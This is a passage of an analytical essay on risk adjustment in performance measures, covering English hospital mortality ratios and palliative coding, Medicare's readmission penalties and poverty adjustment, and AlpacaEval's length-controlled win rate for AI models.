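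A search for non-constant risks can itself go wrong. In *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients*, van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner (2011) followed 240,662 patients at six Dutch hospitals for five years. Patients with a single admission had a mortality ratio of 127, and those with more than 20 had a ratio of 35. The researchers suggest adjusting for the number of admissions. But adjusting for the five-year total would risk removing real differences in survival, because the total depends partly on survival, as someone who dies during a first admission can't have a second. When the researchers instead grouped admissions by how many the patient had already had, the ratios all lay between 90 and 99.

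### Palliative care

Patients in palliative care, which aims to comfort rather than cure, are very likely to die, so adjusting for them seems fair. But whether a patient is recorded as receiving palliative care depends on the hospital's coders and on whether it has a palliative care team. The adjustment can also hide bad care. If a patient becomes terminally ill because of a mistake on the ward and then receives palliative care, the model will count the death as expected.

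In March 2007, new coding instructions extended the palliative code to patients who had no effective treatment left and had support from a specialist team. According to HSJ, a magazine for health managers, Jarman told the public inquiry that three West Midlands trusts had sharply increased their use of the code during 2008. By the third quarter, it covered about 30% of deaths at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at George Eliot and 78% at Walsall. Jarman described this as a concerted effort to remove deaths from the trusts' records. The inquiry found no proof of dishonesty. Walsall said its coders had misread an instruction to correct their underuse of the code.

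Mid Staffordshire's actual deaths changed as well as its coding. Between 2007 and 2009, its expected deaths rose by 50 and its actual deaths fell by 130. Together, these changes would lower the 2005–06 ratio in the table above from 126 to 100. The rise in expected deaths alone would lower it only to 117. Whatever the mix of causes, the new ratio was a poor measure of the hospital's quality of care. *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reports that Dr Foster's 2009 guide put Mid Staffordshire in the top ten for quality of care, while the regulator called it "appalling".

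The Comet's *Lister Hospital Trust refutes claims of trying to ‘hide poor care’* reports that the national share of deaths with a palliative code rose from 3.3% in 2006–07 to 16.4% in 2012–13. At the trust that runs Lister Hospital, the share rose from 9.9% in 2008 to 43.5% in 2012–13, the highest in England.

Leaving palliative care out of the model is unfair in a different way. In slides for one trust, Telstra, a company that analyses mortality for hospitals, warned that this would raise the ratios of trusts with many palliative patients, whereas including palliative care can penalise trusts that record few. Neither choice can be fair to every hospital unless the records reliably show which patients were already dying when they arrived.

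### Comparing two ratios

Even with perfect records, two hospitals' ratios would not be comparable. Suppose 2% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die nationally. At both hospital E and hospital F, the true rates are 3% and 10%, so a given patient would be equally safe at either hospital.

| | Hospital E | Hospital F |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 200 |
| High-risk patients | 200 | 800 |
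| Actual deaths | 24 + 20 = 44 | 6 + 80 = 86 |
| Expected deaths | 16 + 20 = 36 | 4 + 80 = 84 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.22 | 1.02 |

Hospitals E and F both do worse than average only with low-risk patients. E treats four times as many of these patients, so its poorer results with them affect its ratio much more. A league table that places F above E is therefore misleading.

The ratio can even rank hospitals in the wrong order. If E's death rates fell to 2.5% and 9.5%, it would have 39 deaths and a ratio of 1.08. Every kind of patient would then be less likely to die at E than at F, yet E would still have the worse ratio. Roessler and colleagues list five properties that a fair measure should have, including that a hospital with lower death rates for all kinds of patients always ranks higher. The ratio has only two of the five if the reference rates come from outside data, and none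 if they come from the hospitals being compared. Roessler and colleagues also quote the statistician Udny Yule, who warned in 1934 that indirect standardisation was "only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations", such as one hospital and its reference.

This matters more when the hospitals' patients differ more. Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013), in *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, studied 7,243 very premature babies in 11 British neonatal units. For each pair of units, they calculated what the two ratios would be if both units had the same death rate at every level of risk, then divided one ratio by the other. The result should be 1. It ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 among the three units that offered the fullest intensive care, but from 0.79 to 1.68 across all pairs. The most extreme values relied on death rates from a unit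 with only 11 deaths, so they may be too high.

General hospitals are more alike. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, tested Dutch risk models for 50 groups of diagnoses. The effect of urgent admission differed between hospitals in 19 groups, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and the effect of other illnesses differed in 7. They then recalculated the ratios of 61 hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. The ratios moved by 0.72 points on average and by at most 5.5%, and the top five and bottom five hospitals stayed the same. This is good evidence that differences in the share of urgent patients rarely distort Dutch rankings much. It is little evidence about coding, because they treated the hospitals' records as correct.

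Direct standardisation solves the problem in the example. In a common population with equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients, E and F would both have a death rate of 6.5%. But the method needs a death rate for every type of patient, and hospitals often don't treat every type. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) applied a model with more than 5,000 combinations of risk factors to about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, and every hospital lacked patients in some of the combinations. Such gaps can reverse a result. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital is 20% worse than another for both adults and the elderly but comes out 20% better overall, because it treats no children and so has no child deaths to count.

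One proposed solution is to sort patients by predicted risk instead of by combination of risk factors. The analyst divides them into 10 or 20 bands of risk and applies each hospital's death rates in those bands to the national mix. Almost every hospital will have patients in every band. The method still needs accurate records, because a patient whose illnesses are missing from the data will be placed in too low a band.

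### Different methods and avoidable deaths

In the English data, the new method gave nearly the same results as the ordinary ratio. Its results differed more from those of conventional direct standardisation, which used the same patients and risk factors. Two of the eight hospitals that direct standardisation ranked worst were not among the worst 40 under the new method.

Methods that use different risk factors can differ further. Lisa Iezzoni's comparisons of severity measures in the United States found that a hospital's standing could depend on the measure. In 2010, Shahian and colleagues found that four commercial methods for measuring hospital-wide mortality gave conflicting results. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review from 2007, found only six studies that had recalculated death rates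 with different techniques. It repeats one writer's sardonic suggestion that shrewd hospitals might try several methods and publish the most flattering result.

Measures can also differ in their trends. Straight Statistics reports that Dr Foster's ratios fell by 7% in one year, while a measure from a rival company, CHKS, fell by 50% in five years. At Dr Foster's rate, the fall over five years would be only about 30%. Actual deaths in English hospitals had not fallen, so the improvement came entirely from higher expected deaths. Hospitals may have been treating more patients, or sicker ones, but fuller coding would have had the same effect.

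Testing whether the ratio reflects bad care requires a separate measure of care. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) used the share of deaths that were avoidable at 34 English trusts, chosen at random from across the range of ratios. Trained reviewers read the records of patients who had died and classed a death as avoidable if they thought it at least 50% likely that better care would have prevented it. The share of avoidable deaths was only weakly related to the ratio.

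This is less surprising given that most people who die in hospital would have died under good care too. If 4 in every 100 deaths are avoidable at an average hospital and a bad hospital has twice as many avoidable deaths, the bad hospital will have 104 deaths for every 100 expected. Differences in coding could easily hide a gap of 4 points. Reviewers can also miss mistakes that nobody wrote down, so the ratio may still contain some information about care even if it is only weakly related to their verdicts.

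### A reason to investigate

Jarman told the public inquiry that hospital mortality ratios could only be signposts to areas for further investigation. Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in a response on *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, accept that fuller coding over time can change a trust's predicted deaths, as it did at Mid Staffordshire, but argue that the effect within any one year is modest. They say that for a screening tool, it does not matter whether a high ratio is 118 or 122.

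That is a good defence of using the ratio to decide where to look. Mid Staffordshire's ratio was high by three different calculations (127, 116 and 120), and its managers might have found the problems sooner if they had put as much effort into reading patients' notes as they put into coding. At George Eliot, reviewers read the notes of 231 low-risk patients who had died. They found problems that may have contributed to death in 69 cases, many of them infections caught in the hospital, and problems that caused death in 7 more. But without a similar review at a hospital with a low ratio, nobody can tell how unusual these findings were.

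The argument doesn't justify a league table, where the difference between 118 and 122 could move a hospital several places. It also doesn't make a low ratio reassuring, as Mid Staffordshire's place in the top ten showed. Nick Black, one of Hogan's co-authors, advised the public on a BBC radio programme to ignore the figures. In response, Taylor and Aylin defended publication because they think helping patients choose care requires all the available information.

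Investigators can learn more from looking at actual and expected deaths separately than from the ratio alone. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) does this for a trust in Shropshire whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Actual deaths had stayed steady, so expected deaths must have fallen by about 16%. In such a case, the obvious next step is to check the coding and the mix of patients before looking for a sudden decline in care.

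Since 2011 the health service has published its own successor to the ratio, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI). It covers all diagnoses and also counts deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, but it is still an indirectly standardised ratio. The version Nicholl and colleagues used included emergency admission and the Charlson index, the two variables Mohammed and colleagues had judged unsafe.

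The SHMI does not adjust for palliative care because trusts vary so much in how they record it. Instead, NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) gives each trust's share of patients and deaths with a palliative code, so that readers can take it into account themselves. The same release reports many invalid diagnosis codes at 13 trusts and incomplete records at three others. According to the release, some trusts' ratios may also rise because they have begun to report same-day emergency patients in a separate dataset, which the SHMI leaves out. These patients are probably less likely to die than the model predicts, so a trust that stops including them can look worse even if its care has not changed.

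## Medicare's readmission penalties and the question of poverty

England's mortality ratios mainly affected hospitals' reputations, but Medicare in the United States uses a similar ratio to decide how much to pay hospitals. Since October 2012, its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals when too many of their patients return within 30 days of going home. The penalties led to a long dispute over whether the adjustment should account for patients' poverty. They also meant that the accuracy of recorded diagnoses could affect a hospital's payments.

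The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, counts readmissions after hospital stays for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, an unplanned readmission counts regardless of its cause or which hospital admits the patient. If a patient recovers from pneumonia and breaks a hip three weeks later, the new admission counts against the hospital that treated the pneumonia.

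### The ratio and the penalty

CMS fits a regression for each condition:

log-odds of readmission = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u

Each x is a patient's age, sex or recorded illness, and u is the hospital's effect, which is positive if its patients return more often than expected from their records. Statisticians call the model hierarchical because it describes two levels, patients and hospitals. It assumes that the hospital effects follow a bell curve centred on zero.

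The model calculates expected readmissions for a hospital's patients with u set to zero, as at an average hospital, and predicted readmissions for the same patients with the hospital's own u. The excess readmission ratio is the predicted number divided by the expected number.

The English ratio had actual deaths in the numerator, but CMS uses predicted readmissions because a small hospital can have a bad result by chance. Suppose an average hospital would readmit 15% of certain patients, and two hospitals each readmit 20%, giving both an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.33. If hospital effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log-odds scale, the excess readmission ratio is about 1.28 for a hospital with 1,000 such patients but only 1.07 for one with 50, because the model attributes most of the small hospital's excess to chance. This protects small hospitals from unfair penalties, but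 a small hospital that really is bad will also look close to average.

Leaving aside a small correction explained below, the penalty is a sum over the conditions for which the hospital's ratio is above a threshold:

payment cut = sum of (condition's share of the hospital's Medicare payments) × (excess readmission ratio − threshold)

If heart failure accounts for 8% of a hospital's Medicare payments and its ratio is 1.10 against a threshold of 1.00, the cut is 0.8%. CMS applies the cut to the base payment for every patient in traditional Medicare, not only those with heart failure, so a hospital with $50 million in base payments would lose $400,000. The cut can't exceed 3%. Hospitals have 30 days to check the calculation, but they can't correct the underlying claims at that stage.

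For the fiscal year that began in October 2025, Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025) reports penalties of 1% or more for 8.1% of hospitals, smaller penalties for 70.1% and none for 21.8%. Becker's Hospital Review reported that these penalties reflected patients discharged between July 2021 and June 2024. Nearly four in five hospitals lost money because the threshold is now the median of a group of similar hospitals. About half of them exceed it for any one condition, however much they all improve, and each hospital has up to six chances to exceed it.

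### Whether to adjust for poverty

The model doesn't include a patient's income, housing or family. McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty*, point out that poor patients may do worse after going home because they are already sicker, have less support or live in worse conditions. On this view poverty is a confounder, since it affects both where people go for treatment and whether they are readmitted, and a hospital in a poor district is penalized for circumstances it didn't create. The penalties also take money from hospitals whose patients need the most help, and may discourage hospitals from treating such patients.

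Barnett, Hsu and McWilliams (2015) found that patient characteristics missing from Medicare's model explained much of the difference in readmission risk between hospitals with high and low rates. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* cites a study that attributed roughly 60% of the variation in hospitals' readmission rates to the communities around them. It also cites work by Joynt and colleagues, who found that adding neighbourhood deprivation to the model improved the results of safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, and worsened those of other hospitals.

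The argument against adjusting for poverty is that it can hide worse care for the poor. If hospitals in poor districts have too few nurses or send patients home without clear instructions, their patients will return more often, and a regression may attribute the extra returns to the patients' poverty. In the following example, poor patients are no more likely to return than other patients at the same hospital, but hospital G gives worse care than hospital H and treats more poor patients.

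| | Hospital G | Hospital H |
|---|---|---|
| Poor patients | 800 | 200 |
| Other patients | 200 | 800 |
| Readmission rate for both kinds of patient | 20% | 15% |
| Readmissions | 200 | 150 |
| Expected, ignoring poverty | 175 | 175 |
| Ratio, ignoring poverty | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Expected, adjusting for poverty | 184 | 166 |
| Ratio, adjusting for poverty | 1.09 | 0.90 |

Across the two hospitals, 19% of poor patients and 16% of the others are readmitted. Adjusting for this difference removes more than a third of the gap between the hospitals, even though differences in quality of care cause the whole gap.

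A statistician can avoid this mistake by comparing poor patients with other patients at the same hospital, which in this example would show no effect of poverty. But that comparison fails if every hospital gives its poor patients worse care, because the model would then count the resulting extra readmissions as expected. Barnett's and Joynt's findings don't rule this out, since worse care for the poor would also produce a link between poverty and readmission. The communities in the 60% estimate may also differ in medical care as well as in wealth.

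Adjusting for poverty doesn't always change hospital rankings much. *Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries* tested the effect of adding one sign of poverty, dual eligibility, to a model of readmissions after surgery in Michigan. Dual-eligible patients qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Among 61 hospitals, 27 kept the same rank and only six moved by more than one place, though one of them moved by eight. The average adjusted readmission rate changed by 0.1 percentage points. For these hospitals, both the unfairness of omitting poverty and the danger of including it appear small. But dual eligibility is a crude measure of poverty, and surgical patients in one state may not resemble heart failure patients elsewhere.

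### Peer groups

Under a compromise Congress passed in 2016, CMS has sorted hospitals since October 2018 into five groups by the share of their Medicare stays that involve dual-eligible patients. CMS still calculates each hospital's ratio without regard to poverty, but the penalty threshold is now the median ratio in the hospital's group instead of 1.0. If the hospital in the earlier example belonged to a group with a median of 1.03 for heart failure, its cut would fall from 0.8% to 0.56%. The law also requires total payments to stay the same as under the old method, so CMS multiplies the penalties by a correction factor.

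McCarthy and colleagues applied both methods to the same data on 3,173 hospitals, using four of the six conditions.

| | Penalised under the old method | Penalised under peer grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth of hospitals with the most dual-eligible patients | 91.6% | 77.6% |
| All other hospitals | 75.9% | 74.4% |
| All hospitals | 79.1% | 75.0% |

Under the new method, 217 hospitals escaped a penalty and 89 gained one. Those that escaped were often small, rural and without teaching programmes. Between the last year of the old method and the first year of the new one, the median payment cut fell from 0.46% to 0.28% in the group with the most dual-eligible patients and rose from 0.32% to 0.35% among the other hospitals. By fiscal 2026, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association, the average penalty was 0.33% at hospitals with the most dual-eligible patients and 0.35% at those with the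 fewest.

Comparing each hospital only with its peers should produce similar averages like these, so they are not evidence that the hospitals give equally good care. If most hospitals in the poorest group gave bad care, the group's median ratio would be high, and half of them would still escape a penalty for any one condition. But peer grouping hides less than adding poverty to the regression would, because it doesn't change the ratios, which CMS publishes. Anyone who suspects that poor patients get worse care can still compare the ratios across groups.

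Sorting by poverty also doesn't account for illness missing from the records. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, studied this using Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise be in the traditional government plan. Its share of Medicare enrolment rose from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2025. Earlier research had found its members healthier than people with the same recorded illnesses in traditional Medicare. So where many people have joined, the patients who remain in traditional Medicare, the only ones the readmissions programme counted, tend to be sicker than their records suggest.

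Chopra and colleagues corrected the penalties of fiscal years 2019 to 2022 for each hospital's share of Medicare Advantage patients. The correction moved about $284 million a year between hospitals under the old method and $297 million under peer grouping. That was more than half of all penalties and about four times what peer grouping itself had moved. Hospitals with the largest shares of these patients would have paid an average of about $27,000 less a year, and those with the smallest shares about $31,000 more.

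The ratios changed by only 0.59% for heart attack and 0.13% for chronic lung disease, but these changes have such a large effect because most hospitals' ratios are very near the threshold. The dollar figures also depend on an assumption that is difficult to test. Chopra and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, teaching status and several features of each county, and attributed the remaining link between Medicare Advantage and readmissions to unrecorded illness. If hospitals with many Medicare Advantage patients also give worse care, part of the correction repeats the mistake in the example of hospitals G and H.

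### A longer claim form

Readmissions fell after Congress created the programme in March 2010. Part of the fall came from a change in paperwork, though many people credited the penalties. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), explain that an electronic claim had room for only nine or ten diagnosis codes until CMS introduced a format with room for 25, which most hospitals adopted in January 2011. The share of admissions with nine or ten codes fell from 81% in November 2010 to 15% in January 2011, when 70% had eleven or more.

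The programme calculates a patient's risk partly from claims over the previous year. When those claims carried more codes, the same patients appeared sicker and the adjusted rate fell, much as it did in New York when surgeons recorded more risk factors. Here, hospitals needed no new motive to record more, because the old form had cut off their lists of codes.

Ody and colleagues tested this by calculating each patient's risk twice, once from all the codes on each claim and once from only the first nine. The two resulting readmission rates were nearly identical until December 2010 and then diverged. The table shows the yearly change in the adjusted rate, in percentage points.

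| | All codes | First nine codes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to March 2010 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| April 2010 to September 2012 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| Difference | −1.04 | −0.54 |

Removing the extra codes reduced the acceleration by 48%. The remaining 0.54 points a year adds up to a fall of 1.35 points over two and a half years. The test would be unfair if hospitals had moved important diagnoses further down the list after 2011, but Ody and colleagues found that hospitals listed the codes that most affected risk near the top both before and after the change.

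A 2018 University of Michigan study by Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 63% of the reduction to the coding of diagnoses, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Hospital readmission reduction*. The two percentages measure slightly different things. Ibrahim's team measured how much of the reduction came from higher recorded risk, some of which could reflect patients who really were sicker, while Ody's team isolated the effect of the longer form.

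It's also doubtful that the penalties caused the rest of the fall. Earlier researchers had found that readmissions fell further for the penalised conditions than for others, but those conditions had higher rates to begin with. If one rate falls from 20% to 18% and another from 10% to 9%, the first has fallen by twice as many points, but both have fallen by a tenth. When Ody and colleagues compared proportional changes, the penalised conditions had done no better than other conditions, and the penalised hospitals had done no better than other hospitals. They conclude that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as people had thought.

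The longer form distorted the trend more than it distorted comparisons between hospitals, because most hospitals switched to it at about the same time. A hospital that waited until the January 2012 deadline could have looked worse than its neighbours for a while.

### Payment for recorded illness

Hospitals had only a weak incentive to upcode for the readmissions programme, because the model excludes many diagnoses that appear only on the claim for the stay being measured. To gain much, a hospital would have had to add diagnoses to the records of its patients' earlier care. Insurers in Medicare Advantage have a far stronger incentive. CMS pays them a fixed sum for each member and raises it if the member's records show more illness, so an extra diagnosis can bring in money even if the insurer never pays for treatment.

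CMS (2026) expected growth in recorded diagnoses to raise the average risk score in Medicare Advantage by 2.45% in 2027. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) projected that its new policies would raise payments by 2.48%, or over $13 billion, and that rising risk scores would bring the increase to 4.98%. The rising scores would therefore add roughly another $13 billion, mostly because of coding. This is one year's growth, so it doesn't show how much more illness is already recorded for these people than would be if they were in traditional Medicare. Some of the added diagnoses will also be correct.

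One remedy is to restrict which records count. CMS (2026) now excludes diagnoses that come only from an insurer's review of medical charts and have no link to a particular visit, except for people who have switched insurers. Another is to pay for fewer kinds of diagnosis, which leaves fewer to exploit but makes the model less accurate for some patients. Wagner, Almenoff and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Model*, applied an older version of the payment model to 5.5 million people treated in hospitals and clinics for military veterans. Its categories captured mental illness or substance use in about 695,000 of them, while a fuller classification captured almost 2 million. The model underestimated the yearly cost of these patients' care by $2,314 per patient. Because of such omissions, Wagner and colleagues suggest building a separate model for comparing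 hospitals.

The question will matter more as hospital ratings come to include Medicare Advantage patients. *Incorporating Medicare Advantage Admissions Into the CMS Hospital-Wide Readmission Measure* (Kyanko, Sahay and colleagues, 2024) added them to a separate measure that covers nearly all conditions. The average readmission rate barely changed, but 33.1% of hospitals moved to a different fifth of the ranking. In July 2026, CMS decided to add these patients to five measures of hospital deaths (*FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). CMS argues that they now make up more than half of Medicare's members and that including more patients makes a measure more reliable. But if insurers encourage fuller coding of diagnoses, these patients will look sicker than equally healthy people in traditional Medicare, and the measures could overestimate expected deaths at hospitals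 that treat many of them.

### Conditions that arise in hospital

An estimate of a patient's prior risk should leave out any condition that arose in hospital, such as the ward infections in the earlier example of over-adjustment. But an ordinary claim doesn't show whether a patient's kidney failure, for example, began before or after admission.

CMS handles this cautiously. It counts any relevant condition from the previous year's claims, but excludes a condition that appears only on the claim for the current stay if it could be a complication of care. This keeps hospitals from benefiting from their own mistakes, but it also means they get no credit for patients who arrived with a serious new condition of a kind that can also develop in hospital.

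Present-on-admission flags can separate the two. Since 2007 CMS has required most hospitals to mark, for each diagnosis, whether the patient already had it on arrival. Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims*, tested whether the flags would improve the models, using hospital stays from July 2015 to June 2018. They measured each model with the C statistic, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

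| | C statistic, existing rule | C statistic, with flags | Ordinary hospitals that moved to another fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after heart attack | 0.728 | 0.774 | 27.0% |
| Death after heart failure | 0.684 | 0.694 | 16.8% |
| Death after pneumonia | 0.720 | 0.743 | 29.2% |
| Readmission after heart attack | 0.658 | 0.662 | 9.6% |
| Readmission after heart failure | 0.611 | 0.611 | 7.3% |
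| Readmission after pneumonia | 0.637 | 0.638 | 9.6% |

The flags improved predictions of death, especially after a heart attack, and changed many hospitals' positions. They barely improved predictions of readmission, which are poor even in the better models. Diagnoses evidently leave out much of what sends people back to hospital. This is consistent with the argument about housing and family support but doesn't prove it.

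The flags need checking too, because a hospital that marks a complication of its own care as present on arrival is excused for it. Triche and colleagues didn't check the flags against medical records. They cite one study in which the flags were consistent with the records in 74.3% of cases and an Australian study that found 93.4% agreement.

### What the sepsis codes missed

*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) examined how ten German hospitals coded sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors read the full medical records of 10,334 patients and compared them with the codes the hospitals had submitted for payment.

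For the typical risk factor, the codes identified only 53.2% of the patients who had it. They identified 96.2% of earlier organ transplants but only 0.9% of peptic ulcers. The Charlson index, which scores patients' other illnesses and had caused problems in England, had a correlation of only 0.59 between the version calculated from the codes and the version calculated from the charts.

Yet these errors hardly affected the comparison of hospitals. When the researchers identified sepsis patients from the charts but adjusted their death rates with the coded risk factors, the hospitals' results correlated at 0.91 with those based entirely on the charts. Errors about individual patients can largely cancel out if hospitals make them at similar rates. This partly supports the defenders of England's ratios, who had argued that poor coding matters less than it appears to.

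The correlation fell to 0.09 when the researchers also used the codes to decide who had sepsis. The codes identified only 34.4% of patients with severe sepsis, and the share ranged from 10.7% at one hospital to 58.5% at another. Hospitals tended to code the worst cases, so 41.9% of the coded patients died, compared with 27.8% of all patients with severe sepsis. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with severe sepsis, and 28 die at each. If one hospital codes all 100 and the other codes only the 35 sickest, 15 of whom die, their death rates among coded patients will be 28% and 43%. Adjusting for age and other illnesses won't fix this, because the two rates describe different groups of patients.

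Both correlations are rough because they come from only ten hospitals, most of them university hospitals. But the gap between them is very large, and it matters for Medicare's penalty programme, to which CMS added readmission after sepsis in July 2026. Hospitals will get confidential results for fiscal years 2028 and 2029, and the measure will affect their payments from fiscal 2030. American hospitals may code sepsis more consistently than German ones, which often receive no extra money for the diagnosis. CMS could use the two trial years to check this by comparing the codes with patients' charts at a sample of hospitals.

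## AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

Medicare's models leave out conditions that a hospital may itself have caused. AlpacaEval, a popular AI leaderboard in 2023 and 2024, instead adjusted for something each AI model causes, the length of its answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the correction and how it was tested.

AlpacaEval has a fixed list of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of an early chatbot called Alpaca. The model under test answers all of them. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The baseline would score 50% against itself.

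AlpacaEval gives every model the same instructions and judge, so there is no case mix to correct for. It also randomises the order of the two answers the judge compares, because judges can favour a position. It did not adjust for length at first, since people in its data preferred longer answers too. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the AI judge's preference for length in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

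### The regression

The correction begins with a logistic regression for each model's results:

log-odds of a win = a + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ

The first term, a, is the model's strength relative to the baseline, like the difference between two strengths in the Bradley-Terry model.

In the second term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. It equals 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, further length hardly changes the term. The weight φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning for this model.

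The third term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, which γ measures. If the baseline is bad at writing code, for example, its opponents will tend to win on coding instructions. The weight ψ allows this difficulty to affect some models more than others. The term's main purpose is to make the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues estimated the 805 values of γ once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then held those values fixed and fitted a, φ and ψ for each model separately. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores, whereas adding a hospital can change the other hospitals' scores when the reference rates come from the hospitals being compared.

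The last step is to delete the length term and average what remains over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average of 100 / (1 + e^−(a + ψγ))

Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half the instructions and 500 characters longer on the other half. It wins 40% of the time on the first half and 70% on the second, so its raw win rate is 55%. The standard deviation of the length difference is 250 characters, so d/s is 2 for the longer answers. If we ignore the instruction term, the regression gives a = −0.41 and φ = 1.30. The log-odds for the longer answers are then −0.41 + 1.30 × tanh(2) = 0.84, a 70% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero makes the log-odds −0.41 on every instruction, which lowers the model's win rate from 55% to 40%.

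### What the adjusted score estimates

Dubois and colleagues sometimes call length a confounder, but in their method they treat it as an unwanted mediator. They try to estimate a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of swapping one model for another while holding the mediator fixed, in this case at a length difference of zero.

In the earlier example of hospitals C and D, the controlled direct effect of the hospital on deaths, with ward infections held fixed, was zero. This was correct but useless to a patient, who can't choose D's doctors without D's hygiene. A chatbot user's position is somewhat different, because anyone can ask for a shorter answer. Dubois and colleagues argue that a benchmark should reward content over style and shouldn't depend heavily on how a developer words the model's prompt. They assume, as a stated simplification, that the goal is to compare models at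 equal length, and a reader who values thorough answers may not share that goal.

Estimating the direct effect requires further assumptions. One is that nothing influences both which model answers and how the judge votes, which AlpacaEval guarantees by giving every model the same instructions. Another is that nothing outside the regression influences both an answer's length and its chance of winning, which is much harder to guarantee. The model in the worked example may be much better at cooking questions than at tax law. It would then write long cooking answers that win on quality, and the regression would attribute those wins to length. The right score is 40% if the extra 500 characters are padding, but closer to 55% if they are useful. The instruction term can't settle this, because γ describes how hard each instruction is for the baseline, not how well this model answers it.

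Fitting each model separately avoids confusing length with ability when better models write more. AlpacaEval's regression estimates the effect of length only from differences among one model's own answers, just as the effect of poverty can be estimated by comparing patients within the same hospital. The drawback is that a model whose answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's provides little evidence about what would happen at equal length, so its adjusted score depends heavily on the assumed relationship between length and win rate.

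### Asking for shorter and longer answers

Dubois and colleagues first tested whether a developer could still raise a score by asking the model for longer answers. They ran several models three times, once with no special instruction, once asking for as much detail as possible, and once asking for a concise answer that kept all the necessary information.

| Win rate (%) | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
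|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Before the length correction, one sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. After it, the change was less than 10 points. Mixtral's win rate became almost constant, but asking Claude 2.1 for detail could still raise its win rate by 5 points.

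A smaller range isn't always better, since a score that never changed at all would pass this test perfectly. When GPT-4 Turbo is told to be brief, it may leave out things that the user needed, and its score ought to fall. To find out how much of the remaining 8-point drop is bias and how much is lost information, someone would have to check the short answers for omissions. (Later experiments on judges have tried to change an answer's style without changing its content.)

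The correction also moved models on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. A model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. In general, commercial models gained, while openly available models tuned on human or AI preferences lost. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers, intentionally or not.

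A developer can still tune the length of a model's answers to raise its length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a small model, trained to obey length limits, whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. The paper argues that many questions have no obvious right length, and proposes stating a limit in the instruction. An answer that exceeded the limit would then fail to follow the instruction.

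### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The second test was whether the corrected scores agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Among 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

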